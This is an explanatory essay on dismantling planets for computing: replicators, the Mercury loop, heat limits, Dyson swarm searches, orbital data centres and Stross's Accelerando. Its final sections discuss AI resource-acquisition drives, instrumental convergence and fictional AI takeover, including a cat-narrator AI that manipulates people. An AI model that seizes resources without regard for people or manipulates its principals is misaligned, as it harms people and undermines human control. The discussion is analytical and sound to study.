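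The table also shows why most plans start with Mercury and not the giant planets. Removing a kilogram of Jupiter takes about 200 times as much energy as removing a kilogram of Mercury, and most of Jupiter is hydrogen and helium, which are no use for making chips or mirrors. Mercury is about 70 percent metal and gets nearly seven times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth. The asteroids have almost no gravity to overcome, but together they have less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, and sunlight in the asteroid belt is weak.

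### Machines that copy themselves

Nobody could ship enough equipment from Earth to dismantle a planet, so the equipment has to make more of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could do this in lectures in the late 1940s. His machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape of instructions describes, and a copier, which duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The constructor builds a new constructor and a new copier, and the copier then makes a second tape and puts it in the new machine. Because the copier duplicates the tape directly, the tape doesn't need to contain a plan of itself, which would need its own plan, and so on without end. Living cells also use their DNA both as instructions to follow and as a sequence to copy, though von Neumann described the scheme before biologists knew the structure of DNA.

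In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team sketched a self-copying factory that would start as about 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon, dig up and refine lunar soil, and build a second factory in about a year. The team paid close attention to closure, their term for the share of its own parts that a factory can make. They thought more than 90 percent was possible, with the rest, including the electronics, coming from Earth. In the same year Robert Freitas, who worked on the study, published a design for a self-copying interstellar probe. Its 500-tonne replicator would need 500 years to make a copy, mostly because it would collect fusion fuel so slowly.

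Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, take Freitas's 500 tonnes as the upper limit for a replicator's mass. Their lower limit is a proposed molecular assembler of 4 × 10^-18 kilograms. They settle on 30 grams for the replicator that their intergalactic probes would carry, partly because an acorn weighs about a gram and "constructs a giant factory to produce more acorns". The range of 23 orders of magnitude reflects how little anyone knows about designing these machines. Acorns prove that small replicators can exist, but an oak grows in a wet, mild climate, in soil that other organisms have prepared, and it doesn't make mirrors or chips.

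### The Mercury loop

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a species could start colonising other galaxies with a few hours of its star's output. For that they needed a Dyson swarm, and they calculated how long it would take to build one out of Mercury. Each round of their loop goes as follows, with figures that follow from their assumptions:

1. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which receives 9 gigawatts of sunlight. A third of it survives conversion and transmission, leaving 3 gigawatts.
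2. A tenth of this power runs mass drivers, electromagnetic tracks that throw material into space. Each kilogram needs 9 megajoules to escape, so they launch about 33 kilograms per second. The other nine-tenths goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing material, or is lost.
3. Half of the material is suitable for collectors. These weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, as much as half a millimetre of iron, so every second the project launches enough for about 4 square metres.
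4. Five years later the new collectors are in orbit around the Sun. They beam their power back to Mercury, and the mines and launchers speed up.

In the first five years, the original square kilometre of solar collectors powers the launch of enough material for about 670 square kilometres of collectors. After a slow start, the swarm doubles roughly every eight or nine months. Armstrong and Sandberg find that dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of its material launched in the last four years. Repeating the calculation from their stated assumptions gives about 35 years, which is close enough to confirm the result.

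They say that the details hardly matter as long as the loop works at all. This is right for the loop itself, because exponential growth makes up for very poor equipment. The job would take about 125 years if each square metre of collector delivered a hundredth as much useful power, and about 240 years if processing took fifty years instead of five.

Closure matters far more than efficiency. If only 1 percent of the collectors' mass had to come from Earth, as the electronics did in the NASA design, that 1 percent would weigh 1.6 × 10^21 kilograms, equal to nearly a billion years of world steel production at the present rate. The loop therefore needs factories that can keep making every part of themselves from Mercury's rock, including the control chips, without help. Armstrong and Sandberg assume such factories are possible, on the rule that people can eventually do anything nature does and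 can automate any task they can perform. That is a reasonable guess about the next few thousand years, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether such factories will exist in this century.

Waste heat is the other difficulty. On these assumptions, the nine-tenths of the energy that doesn't go into lifting material comes to about 49 megajoules per kilogram of Mercury, six times the energy needed to boil the same mass of iron. If the machines released all of this heat at the planet in the final year, and it had to radiate from the planet's surface, the surface would reach roughly 17,000 kelvins, three times the temperature of the Sun's surface. If the machines had to keep the surface at 1,000 kelvins, the work would take well over 100,000 years.

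Eugene Leitl raised the same objection in 1999, when Bradbury was claiming that nanotechnology could dismantle Mercury in 11 days. Bradbury admitted in *Planetary Dismantlement* that he had glossed over the problem, and proposed several ways around it. The heat could first go into melting the planet's rock, which would make it easier to move. The cargo could leave hot and cool in space. Radiators could stand on diamond stalks above the surface and grow with the project. As a last resort, the machines could boil Mercury away and let the vapour condense on thin surfaces far out in space. At the pace he had in mind, diamond radiators would require a sphere about 20 million kilometres in radius, nearly thirty times as wide as the Sun. He also conceded that moving the material from there into orbits all around the Sun would be an "orbital nightmare".

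Launching the rock while it is still hot is the most useful of these ideas, because faster launching then also removes heat faster. But rock at about 1,300 kelvins carries away only around a megajoule per kilogram. The builders could keep to the thirty-year schedule if they did nearly all the refining in space and if the launchers and power receivers on Mercury wasted no more than about a tenth of the energy that goes into lifting. Otherwise, the rate at which radiators could shed heat would limit the work, which would more likely take centuries than decades.

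### Grey goo is a different idea

Computronium is different from grey goo, though readers often confuse them. Grey goo is a mass of microscopic replicators that consume everything and produce only more replicators, while a smart-matter economy uses replicators to make computers and can switch them to other work. K. Eric Drexler introduced the term "grey goo" in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he imagined a replicator that copies itself in a thousand seconds. With enough raw material, there would be 68 billion of them after ten hours, and they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler pointed out that they would run out of raw material before then.

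The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could not exist. He said a robot that builds things atom by atom would need many fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would hold a reactive molecule in the right place so that it reacted through ordinary chemistry, much as enzymes and ribosomes do. In a 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and that their chemistry can't make steel or silicon chips.

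Drexler and Smalley did not persuade each other. Smalley's argument about fingers was weak against what Drexler had actually proposed, but he was right to ask which chemical reactions an assembler would use, and nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler. Bradbury's 11-day figure depends on whether such assemblers can work, but the Mercury loop doesn't, because its replicators could be ordinary factories with furnaces and machine tools.

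Even if grey goo were possible, it would face the same heat problem as the Mercury loop. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Freitas assumed that turning living matter into replicators takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram, all of which ends up as heat. Replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere, which is still very fast but much slower than Drexler's two days. Faster replicators would produce more warming and be easier to detect. Freitas's figure can be checked from the dry mass of living things, about 10^15 kilograms. Converting it all would release about 10^23 joules, or nearly 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface over 20 months.

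### Searches for other people's swarms

If anyone else has built a Dyson swarm, infrared telescopes might be able to see it. Big Think's *Why create a Matrioshka Brain* quotes Bradbury's description of such a structure as "essentially invisible at visible wavelengths", but it would still have to radiate its waste heat. Warm shells glow in the mid-infrared, which the Earth's atmosphere largely blocks. Wright counts only three space missions that have mapped the whole sky at those wavelengths: IRAS, AKARI and WISE.

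No search has confirmed a Dyson swarm. The physicist Richard Carrigan made the first thorough search, using the IRAS data. Centauri Dreams' *Searching for Dyson Spheres* (2008) reported that he had seventeen candidates left, none of them strong. In 2015 a team that included Wright looked at about 100,000 galaxies in the WISE data and found none that turned more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues searched about five million stars and found seven small, cool ones that gave off more infrared light than the team could explain. Other astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of the seven, which suggested that dusty galaxies far behind the stars were producing the extra light.

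A sky without swarms is fairly weak evidence about the engineering, because it could mean that nobody can build them, that technological species are very rare, or that they want something else. It is stronger evidence against the idea that every advanced species ends up wrapping its star, since even a few such species with a billion-year head start could have filled a galaxy with swarms. Partial swarms would also be easy to miss. All the solar panels people have put into orbit cover roughly a tenth of a square kilometre, by an estimate Wright gives, and block about 10^-19 of the Sun's light.

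### Data centres in orbit

Companies now want to add to that area, for reasons close to Bradbury's. A solar panel in the right orbit is almost always in sunlight, and Google said in November 2025 that it could produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. For its project, Suncatcher, Google described clusters of 81 satellites, each carrying its AI chips, flying within a kilometre of the cluster's centre and exchanging data by laser. It plans to launch two test satellites with the imaging company Planet in early 2027.

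In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, which it described as a first step towards a Kardashev Type II civilization. In February the commission opened the application to public comment, and SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Musk wrote at the time of the merger that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually. By then, companies had put only small demonstrators into orbit. The start-up Starcloud had flown a single Nvidia H100 chip and used it to train a very small language model, and a Chinese group had launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 computing satellites.

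Satellites can get rid of their heat with radiators, though these add weight. Sceptics often say they can't, because there is no air to carry the heat away, but a flat panel at 300 kelvins that radiates from both sides sheds about 800 watts per square metre. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need a little over a square kilometre of radiator, less than half the area of its solar panels.

The price of launches is a bigger obstacle. At Musk's 100 kilowatts per tonne, each kilowatt of computing weighs 10 kilograms. The list price of the cheapest large rocket works out at about $1,500 per kilogram, or $15,000 per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, the price Google thinks launches could reach by the mid-2030s, it would be $2,000 per kilowatt, slightly less than a kilowatt of electricity costs on the ground over five years at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The idea could pay if launches become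 much cheaper and the satellites are that light. But the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars per kilowatt on the ground or in orbit, so cheaper power alone would not save operators very much, and nobody can easily send a technician to replace chips that fail in orbit.

Orbital data centres, even on SpaceX's scale, would be a very small start on a Dyson swarm. Musk's longer-term plan includes factories on the Moon and a mass driver that would launch up to 1,000 terawatts of satellites a year. At that steady rate, SpaceX would need nearly four billion years to capture 1 percent of the Sun's output. The Mercury loop would take only decades because its factories multiply. So far, every data-centre satellite flown has been built on Earth.

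## The novel Accelerando, decade by decade, with its figures checked

*Accelerando* follows the Macx family through the twenty-first century as machines turn the planets into computers. Stross began it in 1998 as a series of stories and spent five years on it. *Asimov's Science Fiction* printed the nine stories between June 2001 and December 2004, and Ace Books published the collected version in July 2005. Most of the stories jump ahead by about a decade, so Stross opens or interrupts the chapters with mock news bulletins that bring the reader up to date. Nearly all the book's figures are in these bulletins.

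The programmer John Walker reviewed the novel on Fourmilab in 2011 and found the joins between its stories sometimes noticeable. He described the scenario as essentially the one in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, to which Stross had added the unintended consequences. He compared these to spam, which few people predicted although many predicted email.

### The Macxes' century

In the 2010s Manfred Macx lives by giving away business ideas. In Amsterdam he gets a phone call from a self-described KGB artificial intelligence that wants to defect. As Joshua Glenn explains in *HADRON AGE SF (42)* (2022), the callers are uploaded brain scans of California spiny lobsters, and Manfred finds them work crewing a space project. By about 2020 the lobsters live aboard an asteroid mine, while human space enthusiasts are still trying to sell Disney the media rights to a colony. Manfred also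 owns a robot cat, Aineko, which becomes far cleverer than it pretends to be. Stross explained in *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003) that the name began as a pun on Sony's robot dog, Aibo.

Manfred's daughter Amber grows up with half of her mind running on processors outside her skull. As a teenager she escapes from her mother to Jupiter, where she sets automated factories to work on the moons and becomes queen of a small state. She then sends a copy of herself, with a few dozen other uploads, to a brown dwarf three light-years away in a starship the size of a drinks can. The lasers that should push the ship home shut down without warning, and the crew is stranded there for years.

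The crew travel through an alien communications network to a Matrioshka brain whose builders have vanished. Only the builders' companies remain, as living programs that prey on visitors. Amber guesses that other technological species end up the same way. Much of this has already happened at home, where companies that can think have pushed people aside and the inner planets are being dismantled.

The travellers return to Saturn in the 2070s. People there live in cities that hang from balloons in the upper atmosphere, and they call the posthuman minds that now run the inner solar system the Vile Offspring. For reasons nobody at Saturn understands, the Vile Offspring reconstruct dead people from their writings and their descendants' genes, simulate their lives, and transmit them to Saturn. Charities there give each arrival a body and a list of frequently asked questions, including a warning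 that they probably have no employable skills. Amber stands for election on a promise to build a starship and evacuate everyone. She thinks they have at most a billion seconds, about 32 years, before the Vile Offspring come for their matter too.

By then shells of tiny computers block so much sunlight that plants on Earth are dying, and a lattice of space elevators around the equator has begun to carry the planet's matter away. The last chapter, *Survivor* (Stross, 2005), describes humans living in spinning cylinders between the stars, with the old solar system off limits.

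The bulletins mark the stages with these figures:

| Period | Computing power | State of the planets | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010s | Babies and new chips each add 10^23 MIPS a day | Untouched | No total |
| 2030s | 10^33 MIPS | First settlers near Jupiter | Almost 9 billion |
| 2040s | 1,000 MIPS per gram | Work has begun on the asteroids and near Jupiter | No total |
| Around 2050 | 10^42 MIPS | Mercury gone, Venus next | About 10 billion |
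| 2070s | Inner planets approaching one bit per atom | Mars and the Moon coming apart | About 11 billion, some of them dead |
| 2080s | No total | Earth is the last rocky planet | 6 billion, or 60 billion with copies and simulations |

### Brains, chips and one MIPS per gram

The planets weigh about 2.7 × 10^27 kilograms, so the novel's 2 × 10^27 is slightly low. With the novel's figure, one MIPS per gram comes to 2 × 10^36 instructions per second.

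The timetable for reaching the threshold roughly matches the growth rate Stross gives later. In the 2010s factories add 10^23 MIPS a day, and he puts the threshold a little under eleven years away. His bulletin for the 2030s gives the machines' doubling time as twenty million seconds, about seven and a half months. If output had always grown at that pace, the machines already running in the 2010s would total about 3 × 10^25 MIPS and would need sixteen doublings, or ten years, to reach the threshold. He then makes a small slip by writing that the time left is down to "single-digit years".

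His figure for the human brain is a much bigger problem. In the same bulletin, 45,000 babies a day (about an eighth of the real number) also add 10^23 MIPS, so each brain would have to carry out about 2 × 10^24 instructions per second. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match a brain, and unlikely that more than 10^21 would be needed.

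Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain, but there is also a physical reason to think the novel's figure is too high. If each instruction erased one bit, the Landauer limit implies that a brain at body temperature would give off at least 6,500 watts, while a real brain uses about 20.

In the novel, thirty million chips match the total processing power of the day's babies, so each chip must run at about 3 × 10^21 instructions per second. That is roughly 700,000 times the speed of Nvidia's B200, and Stross has factories making these chips in the 2010s.

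Carlsmith's figure for the brain's speed is about two billion times lower than the novel's, which changes most of the novel's comparisons between people and machines. With his figure and the novel's rate of growth, new chips would have overtaken newborn babies in computing power twenty years earlier, in the 1990s. About 360,000 babies are born each day, and by his figure their brains have as much computing power as 80,000 B200s. Chip makers in 2026 probably produce within a factor of ten of that each day, though nobody publishes complete sales figures. The book's first milestone may therefore be happening now, about a decade late and with far less computing power than Stross supposed.

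In the novel, the threshold of one MIPS per gram gives the solar system about a hundred times the brainpower of the human species. With Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, it would be more like 240 billion times. Matching the computing power of everyone alive would take only about 1.8 billion B200s, which would use around half of the electricity the world generates. Nobody knows how to make those chips do everything people do, but if Carlsmith is roughly right, machines could match all of humanity without anyone dismantling a planet.

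Stross introduced the threshold as the point of singularity, but little happens in the book when the solar system crosses it. In the 2030s the result is "still pretty dumb". The 2080s bulletin puts the singularity about a billion seconds in the past, which would be the 2050s, and adds that nobody is sure when it happened or whether it did. This later account is more believable than the original idea, because the total number of instructions per second is a poor guide to what the machines are doing with them.

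### Heat, sunlight and missing planets

Growth slows sharply in the 2040s. Stross's figure of 10^33 MIPS for the 2030s works out to 500 MIPS per gram, and this only doubles to about 1,000 over the next ten years, compared with sixteen doublings at the earlier pace. Stross sensibly explains that the machines have used up the matter they can easily reach. Nearly all the matter in the solar system lies deep inside planets, so they will have to take the planets apart to get more.

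Waste heat should have stopped the machines sooner. At 1,000 MIPS per gram, the solar system carries out 2 × 10^39 instructions per second. If each instruction erased one bit at 300 kelvins, the machines would give off heat at 33 times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth. Some of the machines are among the asteroids or near Jupiter, but Earth could hold only a small fraction of the rest. The novel's scenario therefore requires reversible computing before the dismantling has properly started.

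The shells of around 2050 need reversible computing even more. Stross gives them 10^42 MIPS, or 10^48 instructions per second. At one erased bit per instruction and 300 kelvins, they would use about 7.5 times the Sun's entire output. At 40 kelvins the Sun's output would be just enough, but the novel's machines are hot. In the next chapter the processors orbit no farther out than Mercury used to, and their backs glow dull red. At 900 kelvins, a reasonable temperature for that colour, they would need more than 22 times the Sun's output, so only reversible machines could reach 10^42 MIPS there.

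The number of processors is also wrong. Stross has a million billion of them in orbit, each the size of a fist, though in the previous chapter they were the size of rice grains. At a kilogram each, the fist-sized processors would weigh about as much as an asteroid ten kilometres across and catch less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Blocking most of it would take several billion times as many.

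Mercury disappears within about ten years, a third of the time allowed in Armstrong and Sandberg's already optimistic plan. Yet in the 2070s the novel lists it among planets that are only "well on the way to disintegration". This inconsistency is one place where the joins Walker noticed are easy to see.

Stross treats Jupiter more carefully. In the 2070s bulletin, he writes that dismantling the planet would take thousands of years, and that even the Sun's whole output could not lift Jupiter's mass in less than centuries. He is right, because the minimum energy needed to disperse Jupiter equals about 170 years of the Sun's total output. A project using a tenth of that output would take more than a thousand years. Many futurists skip this point and talk as though a swarm that can dismantle Mercury could dismantle Jupiter soon afterwards.

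Stross seems to greatly understate the capacity of the finished computer, however. Around 2050 the posthumans plan to convert every planet, which would make room for as many minds as if every star in the galaxy had ten billion people. With 200 billion stars, that is 2 × 10^21 minds. But they soon reach 10^42 MIPS using a thousandth of the planets' mass, and at the novel's own rate for a brain, that would already run 200 times as many minds. Either each mind needs far more computing than a brain, or Stross worked out the two numbers separately.

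### A nice take-off or an extinction

In *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Raemon (2025) presented the novel as fairly hopeful. He was responding to people who expect AI to advance gradually, with many rival powers and defences good enough to keep any one of them from taking over. He complained that they usually picture only the early years, when the world still makes sense to a human observer. *Accelerando* carries the same assumptions through to the end of the century. He thought the story was about as optimistic as such a world could plausibly allow, unless someone first built a powerful friendly AI that set permanent safeguards.

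Raemon found even the novel's limited optimism hard to believe. In the last chapter, humans survive around brown dwarfs because the posthumans leave them alone, and a single expansionist power could change that.

Amber explains this by saying that a mind that leaves the crowded centre of a Matrioshka brain loses its fast connections to everyone else, and that the economy at home changes beyond recognition before it reaches another star. One commenter replied that financial contracts could solve this problem. If a distant star system will be valuable one day, a claim on it can be sold through a long chain of buyers, each planning to resell it slightly later, so even a very impatient trader gains by sending a probe now. Raemon also wondered why nobody in the book would rather rule an empty solar system than live in the slums of a full one. These are strong objections, because one exception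 in billions of years would defeat Amber's explanation.

Stross then joined the discussion and disagreed with the word "nice". By chapter 8, he wrote, "most of humanity is dead", and the rest are refugees. He said the narrator is Aineko, the cat, which took the form of a pet because that makes people easier to manipulate. Aineko is not benevolent, and the survivors in the final chapter are simulations that it runs for its own purposes.

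Stross's account, given twenty years later, is good evidence of what he intended, but the text only partly supports it. In the 2080s bulletin in chapter 8, there are still six billion people even on the narrow count, and most of those with bodies live on Earth. Only a few million have reached Saturn. If the Vile Offspring take Earth apart before the others escape, most of humanity dies, but later than Stross remembers. The last chapter describes its human beings as people with families, tribes and habitats, and a reader has to distrust the narrator to conclude that they are simulations. Raemon answered that he had missed this or forgotten it.

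Whichever reading is right, most people in the book have lost control of the solar system by the 2070s.

Literary scholars have mostly read *Accelerando* as a dark book. Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, calls it a dystopian view of humanity's economic future. He points out that the novel reverses Thomas Malthus's fear that population would outgrow the food supply. In the novel, production grows far faster than population. Bangladesh is on course to become richer than Japan, and the refugees at Saturn get free food and housing. Yet nobody with an ordinary human mind can take part in Economics 2.0, Stross's name for the economy that produces most of the wealth.

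Manfred had expected abundance to end competition. He believes in "agalmics", the study of how to produce and share goods that are not scarce. Marszalski traces the term to an essay by Robert Levin. Levin's example is free software, since a programmer who gives it away loses nothing and gains users who report bugs. Manfred tells his wife that the problem of allocating resources will be over within a decade. He is wrong, because minds that can always use more computing power can always use more matter and energy. By the 2050s they want the silicon in the Earth.

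Other critics argue that the novel is about capitalism perfected. In their reading, exploitation continues after the singularity under programs that people can neither understand nor resist. Some of the dialogue supports them. An alien program tells Amber that individuality "reduces the efficiency of a capitalist economy", and she later warns that if people don't get out of the way of the new allocation systems, "they'll reallocate you". One of Stross's bulletins seems to contradict this reading by announcing that capitalism has collapsed and that superior methods of allocation have replaced it. The critics still have the better case on this point, because although prices and private owners may have gone, the pressure to put every resource to its most profitable use remains, and people are now one of the resources.

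### What the novel is good for as a forecast

Raemon sensibly argued for taking the book seriously because Stross wasn't trying to bring about a political outcome, which removes one common source of bias. But Stross needed a story that human readers could follow, which Raemon also noted as a source of bias. The Macx family are present at nearly every turning point of the century, and Manfred, who would be about a hundred, comes back as a flock of pigeons and then as a young man.

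A novelist who follows a scenario for a century has to decide what causes what, which a futurist with a single graph can avoid. In *Accelerando*, the machines take planets apart because accessible matter is scarce, and they stay close to the Sun because signals are slow. Companies can already own property, so programs that control companies can own it too, long before any parliament votes on rights for AI. Forecasters can examine each of these links separately, and some would be easy to miss in an argument that dealt with computing, engineering and economics one at a time.

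Stross chose every outcome in Accelerando, so the novel isn't evidence of how likely those outcomes are. Even if his figure for the brain is wrong by a factor of two billion, hardly a scene would have to change, because the numbers add atmosphere and the plot doesn't depend on them. In a forecast, the same error would move dates by decades. A detailed story also feels more convincing than a bare outline, even though it is less likely to come true.

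One LessWrong commenter compared *Accelerando* with Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In Vinge's novel, explorers wake an ancient program, and the right algorithm is enough to produce a hostile superintelligence. In *Accelerando*, society becomes incomprehensible to humans because it has built so much hardware. Both plots are coherent, so neither is evidence about whether software or hardware matters more.

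### Stross against the singularity

Stross does not believe in the future he described in *Accelerando*. Readers kept writing to him on the assumption that he did, so in June 2011 he published an essay to correct them, which Robin Hanson quoted in *Stross on Singularity*. "Santa Claus doesn't exist," he wrote, though he admitted he couldn't prove a negative. He also thought the free-market libertarianism popular among singularity enthusiasts would lead either to failure or to a very unpleasant kind of feudalism.

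The essay, *Three arguments against the singularity*, deals with human-level AI, uploading and the idea that we live in a simulation. Stross's main argument about AI is that we will build the kind of machines we want, which will treat our needs as their own and have no separate self to look after. He thinks such a system would be no more likely to make itself more intelligent and adopt different motives than your right hand is to "grow a motorcycle" and ride off without you. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes his conclusion that there would be neither a hard take-off nor a slow one, only "increasingly solicitous machines" all around us.

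He was partly right. Most people in 2026 do meet AI as an assistant that tries to be helpful. The argument is weak where it assumes that nobody would have a reason to build a system that improves AI. AI companies have an obvious commercial reason, and they already use their models to help develop the next ones. A machine can do this work without a sense of self or a wish to escape, as long as its owner gives it the task.

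Stross was more open-minded about uploading, which he called "not obviously impossible" unless one believes that mind and body are separate substances. He expected a practical method to set off long theological arguments. The novel goes well beyond this, with hundreds of millions of people uploading themselves within a few decades.

He has become harsher since. In a November 2023 passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he complained that rich technologists had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". He insisted that science fiction writers are entertainers, not futurists. In his 2025 comments on Raemon's post, he described belief in the singularity as Christianity rebuilt by people who think they have given it up. He also mentioned a space opera he had been writing since 2015. It has no singularity, no uploading and no practical route to superintelligence,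 but belief in these things gives rise to successful religions that fight holy wars.

The comparison with religion may explain why some people find the idea attractive, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. He also called current AI a bubble inflated by Silicon Valley and was "pretty certain" it would burst within a few months, but by October 2026 it had not. Raemon agreed there was a bubble but doubted that a crash would settle much, since the internet went on to dominate the economy after the dot-com crash.

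## Why anyone would convert everything, and whether Earth would be spared

Even if machines can take planets apart, someone has to want them to, and to keep wanting it until hardly anything is left. The builders might want room for more minds, or computing power for some other goal. Competition might push them into it, or they might believe the universe is meant to end up that way. It could also happen by accident. Most of these are good reasons to convert some matter but much weaker reasons to convert all of it.

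### Room for more minds

In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many people the solar system could hold as software. He allowed 10^15 bits for a human mind and a thousand times more for a simulated body and its surroundings, so a city of a million people would take 10^24 bits. If every 100 atoms store one bit, the solar system's 10^56 atoms could hold 10^30 such cities, far more than his figure of 10^22 stars in the visible universe.

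Nearly all those atoms are in the Sun, which the cities would also need for power. The heavier elements outside the Sun contain about 5 × 10^51 atoms, enough to store 5 × 10^25 cities. If a brain needs 10^15 operations per second, as Carlsmith thought likely, and each operation erases 1,000 bits, an ideal swarm at 300 kelvins could run only about 10^23 cities on the Sun's whole output. Moravec's estimate was therefore several million times too high, but the corrected number of cities is still larger than the number of stars he counted.

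Anyone who believes that each extra happy life makes the world better has a reason to keep converting matter until none is left. Most people don't act on that belief, and a species that stops growing doesn't need more room. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024) points out that human population and energy use could level off far below what the planet's sunlight would support, so other species would not necessarily have to expand to subsist either.

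In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), most of the characters are software and could copy themselves at will. They live in computers small enough to bury under the Siberian tundra, create few new minds, and leave the planets alone. They set out for the stars only after a gamma-ray burst kills nearly everything on Earth, to learn why their physics failed to predict it. One passage dismisses conquering the galaxy as what bacteria would do if they had spaceships. Egan shows that a society of uploads can be coherent without growing, but not that every member of a real one would choose not to expand.

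Moravec explained the conversion by market competition rather than by anyone's wish for more people. In his scenario, minds buy memory and computing time, and those that earn too little shrink and disappear. Some make a living by converting undeveloped matter, so the conversion continues as long as they can find buyers.

### Useful for almost any goal

A machine might want computing power without caring how many minds exist. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would have "drives", tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot that only wants to play chess. Space, time, matter and energy would all help it play more or better, and its goal gives it no reason to care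 whom it hurts in getting them. Marvin Minsky had imagined an AI that consumes the Earth to build supercomputers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the argument into two theses. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as survival, better technology and more resources, help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

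Bostrom applied this even to modest goals. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can finish in a minute, but it can then use more resources to keep checking the count, because each check slightly raises the chance that it has succeeded. A machine whose goals concern only one planet could use the others for defences and for computers to plan how to run that planet. He accepted that the benefit of each further planet would fall steeply, but so would the resources needed to acquire it, since a single successful self-copying probe could start the colonisation of everything within reach.

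This argument applies only to a machine that keeps maximising and has no better use for its effort. A machine that stops at "probably 32" would leave the planets alone. Bostrom also limited his strongest conclusion to a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals. He said that nobody fully understands how the reasons change for an agent that suspects other powerful agents exist.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to challenge the thesis. He asked what an agent called Sia would probably choose if her desires were random. He found a bias towards preserving her desires and keeping her options open, but concluded that we shouldn't think she is more likely than not to acquire resources. This is a useful warning against treating convergence as proven for all possible minds. It is weaker as a forecast, because his models leave out the most important case, in which an agent collects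 resources now to use later. Developers also don't choose goals at random. They train AI systems to finish difficult tasks, and more computing power helps with most of those.

The usefulness of computronium is the motive that assumes the least about what machines will value. How much matter they would convert for this reason depends on whether their goals can ever be fully met.

### Colonists in a race

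In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Robin Hanson (1998) tried to predict how space colonists would behave without assuming he knew what they wanted. He assumed that they differ in their values, act independently, and can't enforce property rights over empty star systems, so whoever lands first gets the system. The descendants of the fastest travellers would then eventually dominate the frontier, whatever the first colonists cared about. In Hanson's model, each frontier colony grows quickly and uses its resources to launch "seeds", of which on average only one survives to found another colony. Toughness matters so much that a million seeds are worth as much as a trillion with half the penetrating power.

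In the model, colonization leaves large quiet regions full of unused resources, although the paper's title suggests that competition uses up everything. Very few colonists stay behind the frontier, and those who do are in a hurry to catch up, so they don't begin slow projects such as a Matrioshka brain that would compute for a billion years.

Colonists with other goals might also keep pace. They could travel as fast as anyone until no empty systems remained within reach, and only then turn to what they cared about. The instructions for this would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. The race would eventually end, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. But the colonists would need enormous patience, and their goals would have to stay the same through every copy.

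Inside one solar system, owners or governments can defend a claim because help is never more than a few months away. Competition could still cause a rush if each power feared that a rival would take Mercury first. *Accelerando* depicts such a rush in the 2040s. In excerpts that Raemon reprints, Stross calls it a "cosmic land grab" in the asteroid belt, and Greenpeace sends squatters to occupy Eros and Juno. A treaty could stop such a rush if the signatories could enforce it. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

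### Cosmic purpose

Some writers think the universe is heading towards this outcome and that people should welcome it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil divided history into six epochs. The first five run from physics and chemistry through life, brains and technology to a merger of people with their machines. In the sixth, the universe "wakes up" as intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computing.

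Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 and gives the idea a physical justification. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote as Beff Jezos. He and his co-founders claimed that thermodynamics favours systems that capture and use more energy, that civilisation should follow this tendency up the Kardashev scale, and that there is no special reason to stay loyal to biological life.

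Even if nature did have such a tendency, that wouldn't make it good. The physics also gives intelligence no special role, since ordinary dust already turns starlight into infrared. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) suggests that a society trying to produce as much entropy as possible would probably harness starlight with something like dust.

Elon Musk has more power than Kurzweil or Verdon to act on such a belief. When SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, he described the mission as making a "sentient sun" to understand the universe and carry consciousness to the stars. A sense of destiny may determine which projects begin, but they would need revenue to continue all the way to a Dyson swarm. Musk's satellites have to earn it from customers who buy computing time and don't need to share his purpose.

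Some people who oppose rushing to build superintelligence also want life to spread through space. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares campaign for an international halt to developing superintelligence. Yet Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* quotes a footnote in their book in which they say that Earth-originating life should eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder". They disagree with the accelerationists about the timing and about whether people will survive to take part.

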